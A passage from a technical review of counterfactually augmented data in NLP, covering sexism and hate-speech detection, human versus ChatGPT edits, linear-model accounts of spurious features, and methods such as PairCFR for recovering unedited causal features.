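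About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word, and nobody edited harmless posts to make them sexist. A model could therefore fit most of these pairs by treating any mention of women as a sign of sexism. Gendered words are also common in harmless posts, so a model that learned this rule would be replacing one shortcut with another.

### False alarms on harmless posts

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect on two test sets in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. One consists of tweets containing gendered words or names of social groups, taken from a new source. The other is HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases, many of which mention such groups harmlessly. For sexism, they used only the HateCheck cases about women. The figures below are again for BERT.

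| Task and test | False alarms, originals | False alarms, CAD | Missed cases, originals | Missed cases, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In three of the four tests, the model trained with CAD missed fewer abusive posts but flagged more harmless ones. Some of those harmless posts may come from people describing abuse they have suffered, and removing those posts would hurt the people a moderation system is meant to protect.

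Part of the change could come from the model flagging more posts of every kind. On the tweets, CAD also made the model better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones: the flagged share rose by 31 percentage points for sexist tweets and 21 for harmless ones. On the HateCheck cases about women, these shares rose by 16 and 17 points, so the model became no better at distinguishing the two.

The exception is hate speech on HateCheck, where false alarms fell sharply. The model trained on originals had wrongly flagged statements of affection for minorities, and training on CAD corrected this. Sen and colleagues note that more than half of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, while fewer than a quarter changed the name of a group. The training set also included edits in both directions, from hateful to harmless and from harmless to hateful. False alarms on HateCheck were higher when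 the researchers trained only on edits that changed the name of a group.

### Human and machine editors

A language model might write the edits instead when hiring people is expensive. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with edits from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Flan-T5 (2022) and Polyjuice, an editing tool built on GPT-2. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data from each source and tested it on several new datasets of sexism and hate speech.

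Human edits were the best training data for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits was best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits were almost as good as the human ones, but those of Flan-T5 and Polyjuice were poor, mainly because many machine edits failed to flip the label. For example, Flan-T5 changed "more willing" to "less willing" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women". The new sentence is still a stereotype, but it was labelled harmless in the training set.

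Two of the researchers checked 300 machine edits for each task and found that 57% of those for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had the wrong label. ChatGPT's edits had the wrong label less often than the other models' edits, in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech. ChatGPT also changed more words than people did, about 12 per sexist post compared with 2 or 3, so even its correctly labelled edits were less minimal.

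The comparison between human and machine edits partly reflects the effect of checking, because people had reviewed the human edits and removed invalid ones, while the machine edits went into training unchecked. Sen and colleagues deliberately left the machine edits unchecked, since automation is meant to avoid human labour, but they conclude that someone still has to check the labels.

They also prompted ChatGPT with a few examples to classify the test posts. It often did better than the RoBERTa models trained on CAD, especially for sexism, but its training data may have included some of the older test sets. It did worse than those models on a sexism dataset published after its release.

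These experiments are limited evidence about CAD today because most of them trained older models, BERT or RoBERTa. The newest model trained on human edits was a version of Flan-T5 with 0.8 billion parameters, and it showed similar trends to RoBERTa. *PairCFR* (2024) still used the edited film reviews and sentence pairs of Kaushik and colleagues for training. Gains measured on small models may not carry over to the much larger language models of 2025 and 2026, since BERT already lost much less accuracy on revised reviews than the SVM did.

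## Noise in causal and spurious features as an explanation of the gains

Training on edited film reviews made sentiment models more accurate on product reviews, restaurant reviews and tweets. To explain this, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that a model relies on spurious features when its measurements of the causal ones are noisy. They derive this for a linear regression with two features, then test its implications by replacing words in real text with random ones.

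### One causal feature and one spurious feature

Suppose x₁ measures how much praise a film review contains, x₂ measures how much of its vocabulary is typical of romances, and y is the rating. A hidden confounder z, say the studio that made the film, affects both features. The model is

z = u_z

x₁ = b·z + u₁

x₂ = c·z + u₂

y = a·x₁ + u_y,

where the u terms are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero. The studio affects the rating only through the praise. In the tutoring example, by contrast, family income affected scores directly, so ordinary regression was biased even with perfect measurements.

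Least squares chooses the weights β₁ and β₂ that make β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ as close as possible to y on average. For two features, the solution is

β₁ = [Var(x₂)·Cov(x₁, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)·Cov(x₂, y)] / D

β₂ = [Var(x₁)·Cov(x₂, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)·Cov(x₁, y)] / D

D = Var(x₁)·Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁, x₂)².

Since u_y is independent of everything else, Cov(x₁, y) = a·Var(x₁) and Cov(x₂, y) = a·Cov(x₁, x₂). Both terms in the numerator of β₂ then equal a·Var(x₁)·Cov(x₁, x₂), so they cancel. Least squares gives x₂ zero weight and x₁ its true weight a, even though romance vocabulary is correlated with the rating.

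Now suppose we observe only x₁ + e, where e is independent noise with variance s. The noise raises the variance of the first feature to Var(x₁) + s but leaves all the covariances as they were. The numerator of β₂ becomes

a·s·Cov(x₁, x₂),

which isn't zero if the two features are correlated. Romance vocabulary has become useful as a second clue to how much praise the review really contains.

If every coefficient and variance is 1, each feature has variance 2 and their covariance is 1. The weights are then

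β₁ = 3/(3 + 2s) and β₂ = s/(3 + 2s).

When the causal feature is measured exactly, the regression gives it a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. Measurement noise of variance 1 changes these weights to 0.6 and 0.2. As the noise grows without limit, the weights approach 0 and 0.5, so in the limit the regression relies entirely on the spurious feature.

If x₁ has no noise, adding noise to x₂ changes nothing, because its weight is already zero. But if x₁ has noise of variance 1, adding the same amount to x₂ moves the weights to 0.625 on x₁ and 0.125 on x₂. Noise on laptop prices shifted weight to tutoring in the same way.

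The last column of the table shows the prediction error of these weights in a new setting, where the covariance between x₁ and x₂ has the opposite sign from training. In both error columns, x₁ has noise of variance 1 and x₂ has none, so any further noise affects only training.

| Training data | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Squared error, same setting | Squared error, reversed covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
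| Noise of variance 1 on x₁ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 1.92 |
| Noise of variance 2 on x₁ | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Noise of variance 1 on both | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1.61 | 1.80 |
| Noise of variance 1 on x₁, after an intervention on x₁ | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

More noise on the causal feature hurts performance in both settings, but much more in the new one. Noise on the spurious feature hurts performance slightly in the old setting and improves it in the new one. In this example, noise on x₂ starts to help once the covariance falls below about 86% of its training value, so the covariance doesn't have to reverse.

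If the covariance stays the same, noise on x₂ only does harm. For example, Kaushik and colleagues note that a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews may disappear in reviews of kitchen appliances but persist in reviews of audiobooks.

### Editing as an intervention on the causal feature

Setting x₁ from outside makes it independent of the studio. Romance vocabulary is then correlated with neither the praise nor the rating, so both terms in the numerator of β₂ are zero, however noisily we measure x₁. This gives the last row of the table. Adding noise to x₂ would achieve the same result only if the noise were infinite, and we would have to know which feature to add it to.

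Kaushik and colleagues argue that making CAD resembles this intervention. The editors give each review a second value of x₁ that makes the opposite label correct, although they don't set x₁ at random.

In the linear model, we can give every example (x₁, x₂, y) a partner (−x₁, x₂, −y). The covariance between the features is 1 among the originals, −1 among the partners and 0 in the combined data, so the originals have to stay in the training set, as with the swapped backgrounds.

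### When the label causes the text

The model so far is causal, with the text determining the label. Kaushik and colleagues also give an anticausal version, in which y is the reviewer's actual opinion. The confounder z affects both the opinion and another property of the review, q, such as its genre:

q = a·z + u_q

y = b·z + u_y

x₁ = d·y + u₁

x₂ = c·q + u₂.

When every coefficient and variance is 1, least squares gives x₁ a weight of 0.625 and x₂ a weight of 0.125, although we measured both exactly. People with the same opinion write differently, so x₁ is an imperfect sign of y, and genre supplies some of the missing information. The weight on x₂ would be zero only if u₁ had no variance, that is, if the amount of praise revealed the opinion perfectly.

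Added noise has the same effects as before. Noise of variance 1 on x₁ changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.18, while the same noise on x₂ changes them to 0.64 and 0.09.

Here the researchers intervene on y by asking the editor for a counterfactual review with the opposite opinion. Since the studio no longer influences y, genre is uncorrelated with the opinion, and x₂ again gets zero weight.

The linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* is also anticausal, and it doesn't need a confounder. The label is either +1 or −1 and sets the average of both features. If each feature has an average of +1 or −1 and a variance of 1 within each class, least squares gives both a weight of 1/3, because nothing in the original data distinguishes the causal feature from the spurious one. After edits that move the causal feature to the opposite average, its weight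 is 1/2 and the spurious feature's weight is 0.

So measurement noise is necessary to explain the shortcut only if the text causes the label. The paper with the second model uses the anticausal direction because it matches how most sentiment analysis and NLI data are produced. If that is right, a model will use spurious features in these tasks even without measurement noise.

### From measurement error to imperfectly learned features

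Kaushik and colleagues argue that a deep network trained on a limited number of examples learns imperfect features, and that this has an effect similar to random measurement error, even though the text of a film review is observed without such error. They acknowledge that the analysis is speculative and present the linear model as a useful abstraction, not a full account of CAD.

The derivation assumes that the error e is independent of x₂, which is doubtful for a neural network. Suppose a network tends to overestimate the praise in reviews with a lot of romance vocabulary, so that e has a covariance of 0.5 with x₂ but none with y. In the causal example with noise of variance 1, the numerator of β₂ is then 3 × 1 − 1.5 × 2 = 0. Least squares gives x₂ no weight, but the predictions still depend on genre because the network's measure of praise partly reflects it, so a zero weight on the spurious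 feature doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone.

Intervening on x₁ still works in this case. Least squares gives x₂ a weight of −0.17, which exactly cancels the genre information in the measure of praise. The argument for CAD is therefore more robust than the explanation of why models need it.

If the imperfection comes from too few examples, more data should also weaken the shortcut. The original CAD experiments don't clearly show this. BERT was about five percentage points less accurate on revised reviews than on originals, whether it trained on 1,707 original reviews or on 19,000.

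The SVM also relied on genre words, and it uses weighted word counts instead of learning features. Word counts measure praise imperfectly because they don't capture word order or sarcasm, so the analogy can extend to them, but this kind of error doesn't shrink as the training set grows.

### Replacing the decisive words with random ones

We can test the model without knowing how the noise arises. If the words that editors changed correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words should make trained models rely more on the rest of the review and do worse on text from other sources. Replacing the remaining words should have the opposite effect.

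Kaushik and colleagues had already marked the positions in each original review where an editor replaced or inserted something. For the new test, they replaced between 0% and 100% of either these decisive words or all the other words with random words from the vocabulary. They trained models on the altered versions of the 1,707 original reviews, repeated this five times and averaged the results. The out-of-domain test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

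| Model and test set | No words replaced | All decisive words replaced | All other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | 87.8% | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2% | 46.5% | 76.9% |
| SVM, Twitter | 62.5% | 50.1% | 66.4% |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9% | 51.5% | 81.4% |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.3% |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2% | 56.1% | 61.8% |
| BERT, Twitter | 76.4% | 52.6% | 58.7% |
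| BERT, Yelp | 83.7% | 52.3% | 70.1% |

The SVM behaved as the linear model predicts. Without the decisive words, it lost 11 points on film reviews and about 28 on Yelp (28.7 in the paper's text, 28.4 in its table). Without the other words, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp and nearly 4 on Amazon and Twitter. A recurrent network showed a similar pattern, except for a small loss on Twitter.

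Accuracy on revised film reviews shows even more clearly what the models had learned. A model that reads only the words shared by an original and its revision gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracies on originals and revisions should add up to 100%. After training without the decisive words, BERT scored 69.0% on originals and 31.8% on revisions, a total of 100.8%. The SVM scored 76.7% and 17.1%, a total of 93.8%.

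These scores on originals also make the shortcut look stronger than it did in the earlier study, where models trained on reviews with the edited passages deleted reached only 49% to 60% on originals. It isn't clear why replacing the passages with random words gave such different results.

BERT fits the prediction less well. When all the other words were random, it lost 13.6 points on Yelp, 14.4 on Amazon and 17.7 on Twitter. These losses were smaller than those without the decisive words, but the linear model predicts a gain. Kaushik and colleagues sometimes predict an improvement on new sources and sometimes comparatively better performance, and BERT's results support only the second, weaker prediction.

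Replacing 10% to 30% of the other words did raise BERT's accuracy by more than one point on Yelp and by two or three on Amazon, but this may not be due to removing spurious features. BERT's accuracy on revised reviews rose from 82% to between 91% and 93% after 10% noise on almost any choice of words, including those that a saliency method had rated most important. The only exception was noise on the words that editors had changed. The noise-free model may have been trained under slightly different conditions, or a little random noise may reduce overfitting.

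The researchers repeated the test on a different set of film reviews, in which people had highlighted passages that indicated the sentiment but hadn't rewritten anything. Longformer, a pretrained model for long texts, lost 26.4 points on Yelp without the highlighted words. The paper's text reports a 3.9-point gain without the other words, but the table shows a 3.9-point loss, from 88.6% to 84.7%. The SVM's losses on Yelp were similar in the two conditions, at 16.9 and 14.6 points.

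### Losses under both conditions in language inference

For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to distinguish entailment from contradiction in SNLI pairs with at least ten highlighted words. The test sets included MNLI and the SNLI pairs with revised premises or hypotheses. Without the highlighted words, BERT's accuracy fell by 20 points on SNLI and 21 to 32 on the other test sets. Without the remaining words, it fell by 6 points on SNLI and 2 to 6 on the others.

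This comparison is unfair because many of these pairs contain far more highlighted words than other words, so replacing all the highlighted words destroys more of the text. The researchers therefore repeated it with pairs where the two counts were within 30% of each other.

| Test set | No words replaced | Highlighted words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.0% | 69.7% | 74.9% |
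| Revised premise | 66.9% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Revised hypothesis | 79.2% | 61.8% | 70.8% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as its training set | 74.1% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 76.1% | 54.4% | 61.1% |

The difference between the conditions was smaller here. Replacing the other words lowered accuracy by 15 points on SNLI and on the last MNLI test set, so the drop was no smaller on the new source. Replacing the highlighted words lowered it by 20 points on SNLI and by 15 to 22 elsewhere. The highlighted words clearly matter more, but there is little sign that replacing them made BERT rely on features that fail in new settings. Accuracy close to 50% also can't fall much further, which limits the drops on the harder test sets.

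Even the clear results for the SVM don't show that measurement noise is the mechanism. Both the causal and the anticausal model predict them. They would also follow if words of praise and blame occur in all kinds of reviews, while words about films don't. Replacing "excellent" would then remove a word that a model can use on Yelp, but replacing "script" would not.

### Highlighting the causal words without editing them

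If people can identify the causal words, telling the model which ones they are might be enough. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, tested this on the highlighted film reviews. One of their methods trains a model to pick out the words a person would highlight, then trains a second model to predict the label from those words alone. In the linear model, this amounts to deleting x₂.

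With ELECTRA, another pretrained model, accuracy on film reviews stayed at about 93%. It rose from 79.0% to 94.7% on Yelp and from 72.8% to 84.2% on Amazon, but didn't improve on tweets. These gains are larger than those from CAD in the earlier experiments, but the training sets and models differ, so we can't compare the methods directly.

The same method made ELECTRA worse at NLI. Its F1 score fell from 96.0 to 85.4 on pairs like those in training, and from 86.5 to 77.1 on MNLI. A gentler method, which trains one model to predict both the label and the highlights, also lowered its scores on MNLI. Huang and colleagues similarly found that CAD helped no more on MNLI than the same amount of ordinary data.

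Katakkar and colleagues suggest a reason. In the film reviews, people highlighted about 21% of the distinct words at least once, compared with about 80% in NLI. "Amazing" nearly always counts in a film's favour, but the same word in an NLI pair can signal entailment or contradiction, depending on the other sentence. The linear model gives x₁ a single fixed weight, a, so it may describe sentiment reasonably well but NLI poorly.

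Even for sentiment, the causal words are less stable than the linear model assumes. The researchers checked whether each highlighted word that also appeared in Yelp reviews was more common with the same label there. This was true of 65% of the words on Yelp and only 48% on Amazon, when chance would give about half. This is probably partly because highlighted passages contain many ordinary words as well as praise and blame.

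### Words chosen by attention and saliency

Software could choose the decisive words more cheaply than people. Kaushik and colleagues tried two methods. One used the words with the highest attention, a weight that a recurrent network learns to put on each word. The other used saliency, which measures how strongly each word affects a model's output.

Neither attention nor saliency reproduced the results for human edits. The SVM lost about 4 points on both film reviews and Yelp when the attended words were replaced, but 10.5 and 5.5 points when the others were. BERT lost 6 points on film reviews and 1 on Yelp when the salient words were replaced, but 34 and 31 when the others were. BERT therefore depended more on the words that saliency left out, the reverse of the result for human edits. With saliency, the SVM showed a weak form of the predicted pattern, losing 7.7 points on Yelp when the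 salient words were replaced and 1.3 when the others were.

Attention and saliency are meant to identify the features a model uses, which include spurious ones if the model has learned a shortcut. Both methods may therefore have worked as intended and still missed the causal words. The number of words selected also matters. If a method selects only a few, replacing the rest destroys most of the review, including much of its praise and criticism.

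The data also show signs of errors. For the second set of film reviews, the SVM's scores after replacing attended words are identical to its scores after replacing salient words, on all five test sets and at every level of noise. One set of scores was probably copied over the other by mistake.

### Automatic rewriting in place of human editors

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether software could replace the editors. They used four style-transfer systems from 2017 to 2020, which try to change a text's sentiment while keeping its content. The systems worked on one sentence at a time and cut off long sentences, and the researchers joined the results into complete reviews. They then trained sentiment models on the original reviews plus one system's versions. For each column, the table gives the best and worst results among the four systems.

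| Training reviews (about 3,400) | Amazon, SVM | Amazon, BERT | Twitter, SVM | Twitter, BERT | Yelp, SVM | Yelp, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | 79.3% | 83.3% | 66.8% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Originals and best system | 74.3% | 78.4% | 62.8% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Originals and worst system | 62.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 62.7% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Originals only | 74.5% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 84.3% |

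CAD did better than every other system on every test set, and this also held for the two other models the researchers trained. By their own figures, style transfer gave better results than the same number of original reviews in only 8 of 48 comparisons, 6 of them on Twitter and none on Amazon, although they say it often did.

The systems seem to have failed mainly because they often didn't change the sentiment, which left reviews with the wrong label. BERT scored 80.4% on original film reviews when trained only on human revisions, but between 37.9% and 70.6% when trained only on a system's output. A score well below 50% suggests that many of the new labels were wrong. The comparison shows that human edits were better than those made by the software of the time, but not that only people can make useful edits. In later tests by Sen and colleagues, ChatGPT's edits were almost as useful as human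 ones.

Newer systems check each edit and try again if it fails. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) have a language model rewrite a text until a separate classifier changes its prediction, with feedback after each failed attempt. Across three language models and several kinds of feedback, the method succeeded for 96% to 100% of film reviews but only 44% to 83% of NLI pairs. They report that training on the rewritten texts makes classifiers more accurate and more robust.

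These success rates depend on the predictions of a BERT classifier, not on a person's judgment of the label, and BERT can itself rely on shortcuts. If it associates horror films with bad reviews, changing "horror" to "romance" may change its prediction even though the reviewer's opinion of the film is the same.

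## Edits that change only some of the causal features

The linear models so far have a single causal feature, and the editor changes all of it. Real sentences usually offer several ways to flip the label, and editors told to change as little as possible tend to use only one. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, by Joshi and He, gives an example from NLI. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is that the two children near the lady are eating something. An editor could turn entailment into contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". But if every editor changes the verb, the number of children is the same in both versions of each pair, and a model can learn to ignore it.

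### When an unedited causal feature looks spurious

Joshi and He analyse this problem in their linear Gaussian model, with lists of features in place of single ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x_r | y ~ N(y·μ_r, σ_r²I)

x_s | y ~ N(y·μ_s, σ_s²I).

Here x_r is a list of causal features and x_s a list of spurious ones. Each is the sum of an average that depends on the label and independent noise.

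Suppose every noise variance is 1 and the vectors μ_r and μ_s have length 1. As with single features, least squares gives weights of μ_r/3 and μ_s/3 on the original data. If editors add −2y·μ_r to the causal features, which shifts the mean of every causal feature to that of the opposite class, the weights become μ_r/2 and 0, as in the robust predictor.

The causal features can be split into x_r1, which the editors change, and x_r2, which they leave alone. In the combined data, x_r2 behaves exactly like x_s, agreeing with the label in the originals and disagreeing in the copies. Least squares gives x_r1 the weights μ_r1/(1 + a), where a = ‖μ_r1‖² is the share of the causal signal that the edits cover, and gives everything else zero. The model therefore stops using the causal features in x_r2 as well as the shortcut x_s.

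### How much of the signal an edit has to cover

Proposition 1 of the paper says when this exchange is a bad one. The test data have spurious features that are unrelated to the label, and the error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the robust predictor. Under the assumptions above, the proposition says that incomplete edits do worse than no augmentation if

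a < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

This threshold appears to be wrong. The proof correctly finds an error of 1/6 without augmentation, but it gives the error with incomplete edits as 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a. To get this, it treats x_r1 and x_r2 as uncorrelated in one term. They are correlated, because both depend on the label, and another term in the same equation takes this into account. With the correlation included throughout, the error is

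(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)),

which is greater than 1/6 only if a < 0.5.

| Share of causal signal edited (a) | Error, published formula | Error, corrected | Accuracy in predicting the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 69% |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 76% |
| 0.60 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 78% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 84% |

The last column, which counts how often the sign of the prediction matches the label, also breaks even at 0.5. The proposition's main point still holds, since edits that cover too little of the signal can be worse than none, but they don't have to be as complete as the published number implies.

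The threshold also depends on the strength of the shortcut. If ‖μ_s‖² equals s instead of 1, incomplete edits do worse when a < 1/(1 + s). With s = 3, edits that cover just over a quarter of the causal signal already help. The proposition assumes a fairly mild change in the test data. If the spurious features pointed to the wrong label in the test data, the model without augmentation would be right only 50% of the time, and editing any part of the causal signal would improve its accuracy.

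### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Nobody has a list of the causal features in a real sentence, so Joshi and He sorted edits by their grammatical form. They used six perturbation types:

- Lexical: replacing a few words without changing their parts of speech, as in "swimming" to "running".
- Insertion: only adding words or short phrases.
- Deletion: only removing them.
- Resemantic: replacing a short phrase, as in "saw" to "had just met".
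- Quantifier: changing number words, as in "many" to "three".
- Negation: adding or removing a word such as "not".

They applied this scheme to the NLI edits of Kaushik and colleagues. For each of the three most common types of edit, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original sentence pairs and 700 edits of that type. The baseline was trained on the same number of unedited pairs from SNLI. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

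| Type of edit in the test | Trained on unedited pairs | Trained on lexical edits | Trained on insertions | Trained on resemantic edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 75.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Insertion | 74.9% | 68.6% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| Resemantic | 76.8% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| Quantifier | 74.4% | 69.9% | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Negation | 69.3% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| Deletion | 65.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

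Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions but lowered it by more than seven points on lexical edits, as the Gaussian model predicts. It also raised accuracy on deletions, probably because a deletion is an insertion with the two versions swapped. The model trained on resemantic edits did better on some other types than on resemantic edits. Joshi and He say it does well on unseen types because the category is broad enough to cover several of the others. The largest loss in the table, on negation, comes from a test set of only 80 examples.

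The harm from lexical edits may have been due to sampling. In the appendix, Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the data, and training on unedited pairs gave worse results on average than in the table. Training on lexical or resemantic edits beat that average on all six tests. Only insertions still did harm, on four of the five edit types that the model had not seen. Joshi and He say that most of the trends held up. The advantage on the edit type seen in training did, but the harm on other types remained only for insertions.

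The harm also nearly disappeared when edits were a small part of a larger training set. With 7,000 examples, of which 10% were edits of one type, no test result was more than 1.5 points below the baseline. Joshi and He suggest that the many unedited examples stop the model from overfitting to one type of edit. In the Gaussian model, however, the spurious features also keep 80% of their original correlation with the label under this mixture, so it preserves a classifier's reliance on them as well as on the unedited causal features.

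The results were more favourable for BoolQ, whose yes/no questions had been edited for Khashabi and colleagues. Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 training questions with edits of a single type. Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on quantifier edits from 61.0% to 70.8%. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 12 tests on edit types not seen in training and fell by two or three points in the other two, both after training on negation.

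### Larger datasets and better pretrained models

A full CAD dataset contains all these types, so its edits might together cover most of the causal features. Joshi and He tested this on MNLI by adding one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions, while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of types, and CAD with all the types did better than the same number of unedited pairs.

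CAD helped on MNLI only below about 2,000 training examples. Beyond that, the accuracy of models trained on CAD levelled off, while models trained on unedited pairs kept improving and overtook them. This explains why Huang and colleagues found no benefit with 8,300 examples. For BoolQ, tested on questions from another dataset, CAD was about as good as unedited data at 1,000 examples and got worse as more was added.

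Joshi and He conclude that the variety of edits grows more slowly than the variety of ordinary examples. The learning curve fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one suggested by Huang and colleagues' results, that counterfactually augmented data (CAD) contains less varied language than the same number of unrelated pairs.

The benefit also depended on the model. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with CAD and 59.7% with unedited pairs, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with CAD and 73.8% without. Joshi and He suggest that a better pretrained model can already learn from the rare but useful examples in ordinary data, so the edits add less. Two models are too few to establish that CAD helps less as pretraining improves.

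### Patterns that editors introduce

Repetitive edits can also strengthen shortcuts. Huang and colleagues suspected this had happened with negation words in NLI. When an editor adds "not" to flip a label, the word is part of the causal signal, but what it implies depends on the premise. A model that treats it as a fixed sign of contradiction will wrongly predict contradiction when the premise contains the same negation.

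Joshi and He found that contradiction was the most common label for original SNLI hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't", and that its share was larger in CAD. Models trained on CAD scored 49.6% on the negation stress test that Huang and colleagues also used, while models trained on the same number of unedited pairs scored 57.5%. The test's sentences are artificial, but the gap was similar on ordinary MNLI pairs that contain a negation word and are not contradictions (55.7% against 63.3%).

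*PairCFR* also reports this drop on the stress test. BERT scored 35.4% with CAD and 41.0% with unedited data, and RoBERTa scored 45.8% and 52.5%.

Word overlap is another known shortcut in NLI, because a hypothesis that repeats most of the premise is usually entailed by it. Among pairs where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, entailment was more common in CAD than in the originals, probably because editors were told to change as little as possible. It isn't clear that this difference made the models worse, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on a test designed to expose the shortcut.

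### Training methods meant to recover the missed features

One response is to keep the existing edits and change how the model learns from them. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the loss of unedited causal features "myopia". They analyse it with a different linear classifier and measure the angle between its weights and those of the robust classifier. With the same variances and vector lengths as before, their formulas also give a break-even point of a = 0.5.

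They point out that a classifier trained on the originals and one trained on CAD make complementary mistakes, so a weighted average of the two can be better than either. If the edits cover half of the causal signal, the best average raises accuracy from 76% to 79% in the example above. The average doesn't identify which features are causal, so it restores a third of the original weight to the spurious features as well as to the unedited causal ones.

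Their training method adds two penalties to the usual objective. The first treats the originals and the edits as two environments and applies Arjovsky and colleagues' invariant risk minimisation to look for features that predict the label in both. The second penalises differences between the model's internal representations of an original and its edit, but only in the parts that don't affect the predictions.

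The theory doesn't explain how these penalties could recover x_r2. An unedited causal feature agrees with the label in one environment and disagrees in the other, just as a spurious feature does. A method can't distinguish the two from the Gaussian data alone, so one that succeeds must get the information from elsewhere, such as the model's pretraining. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are too idealistic and that they ignore interactions between causal features.

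In their experiments, the method improved average out-of-domain accuracy by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. With human edits, the gains were 1.4 to 3.7 points for sentiment and 1.2 to 1.7 for NLI. The largest gain came with automatic edits that had lowered accuracy. RoBERTa scored 90.3% when trained only on the original reviews, 81.6% with the automatic edits added, and 87.5% with both the edits and the two penalties, so the method recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

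Fan and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes. One reviewer wrote of a film that "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained on originals correctly classified the review as positive, while the model trained on CAD narrowly classified it as negative. Adding the penalties to CAD training made the prediction positive again. The researchers suggest that small edits teach a model about words such as "predictable" but not about sentence structures such as "A, but B". They picked five such cases by hand, so the cases illustrate this explanation but don't test it.

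*PairCFR* includes an independent test of their method, with four pretrained models on two tasks. The method improved average out-of-domain accuracy over ordinary training on CAD in five of the eight cases. Accuracy fell in the other three, most for a small sentence-embedding model on NLI, from 51.6% to 47.6%.

*PairCFR* proposes a contrastive loss as the remedy, which trains a model to give similar internal representations to examples with the same label and dissimilar ones to examples with different labels. An original and its edit differ only in the edited features. But the loss must also separate the original from unrelated examples with other labels, and the unedited features can help with that. The method puts each original in the same training batch as its edits, so the loss makes both comparisons together.

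This improved average out-of-domain accuracy over ordinary CAD training in all eight cases, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. Much of the gain for sentiment may come from the contrastive loss alone, since a contrastive method that used no edits scored only 0.3 to 1.2 points lower. For NLI, the edits seem to have contributed more. A contrastive loss that encourages a model to use more features can also bring back spurious ones, as averaging two classifiers can.

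### More varied and less minimal edits

The other response is to improve the edits. *PairCFR* compares training sets that include one to four of the human edits of each SNLI original. Average out-of-domain accuracy rose from 58.6% with one edit to 64.5% with four. *PairCFR* attributes this to diversity, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples. Joshi and He's experiment is better evidence that variety itself matters, because it kept the training set at 1,400 examples.

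With four edits per original, the model also did better than one trained on 20,000 unedited pairs, which averaged 61.2%. Most of that difference came from one stress test. On the two MNLI test sets, the model led by only 1.5 and 0.2 points.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal. The system picks out the main things mentioned in a film-review sentence, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 trained on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence that must include them. One variant also keeps the beginning of the original, up to the point where it stops being neutral. For example, the writer of one original sentence had rented a Dreamcast console to play a game and couldn't wait to buy it. In the new version, the writer "can't recommend it" for the PlayStation 2.

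They trained RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences, 2,203 of them edited, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The first row of the table shows the results of training on the same number of sentences without edits.

| Source of the edits | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Automatic minimal edits, first system | 77.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Automatic minimal edits, second system | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
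| Looser rewriting, neutral beginning kept | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Human minimal edits | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

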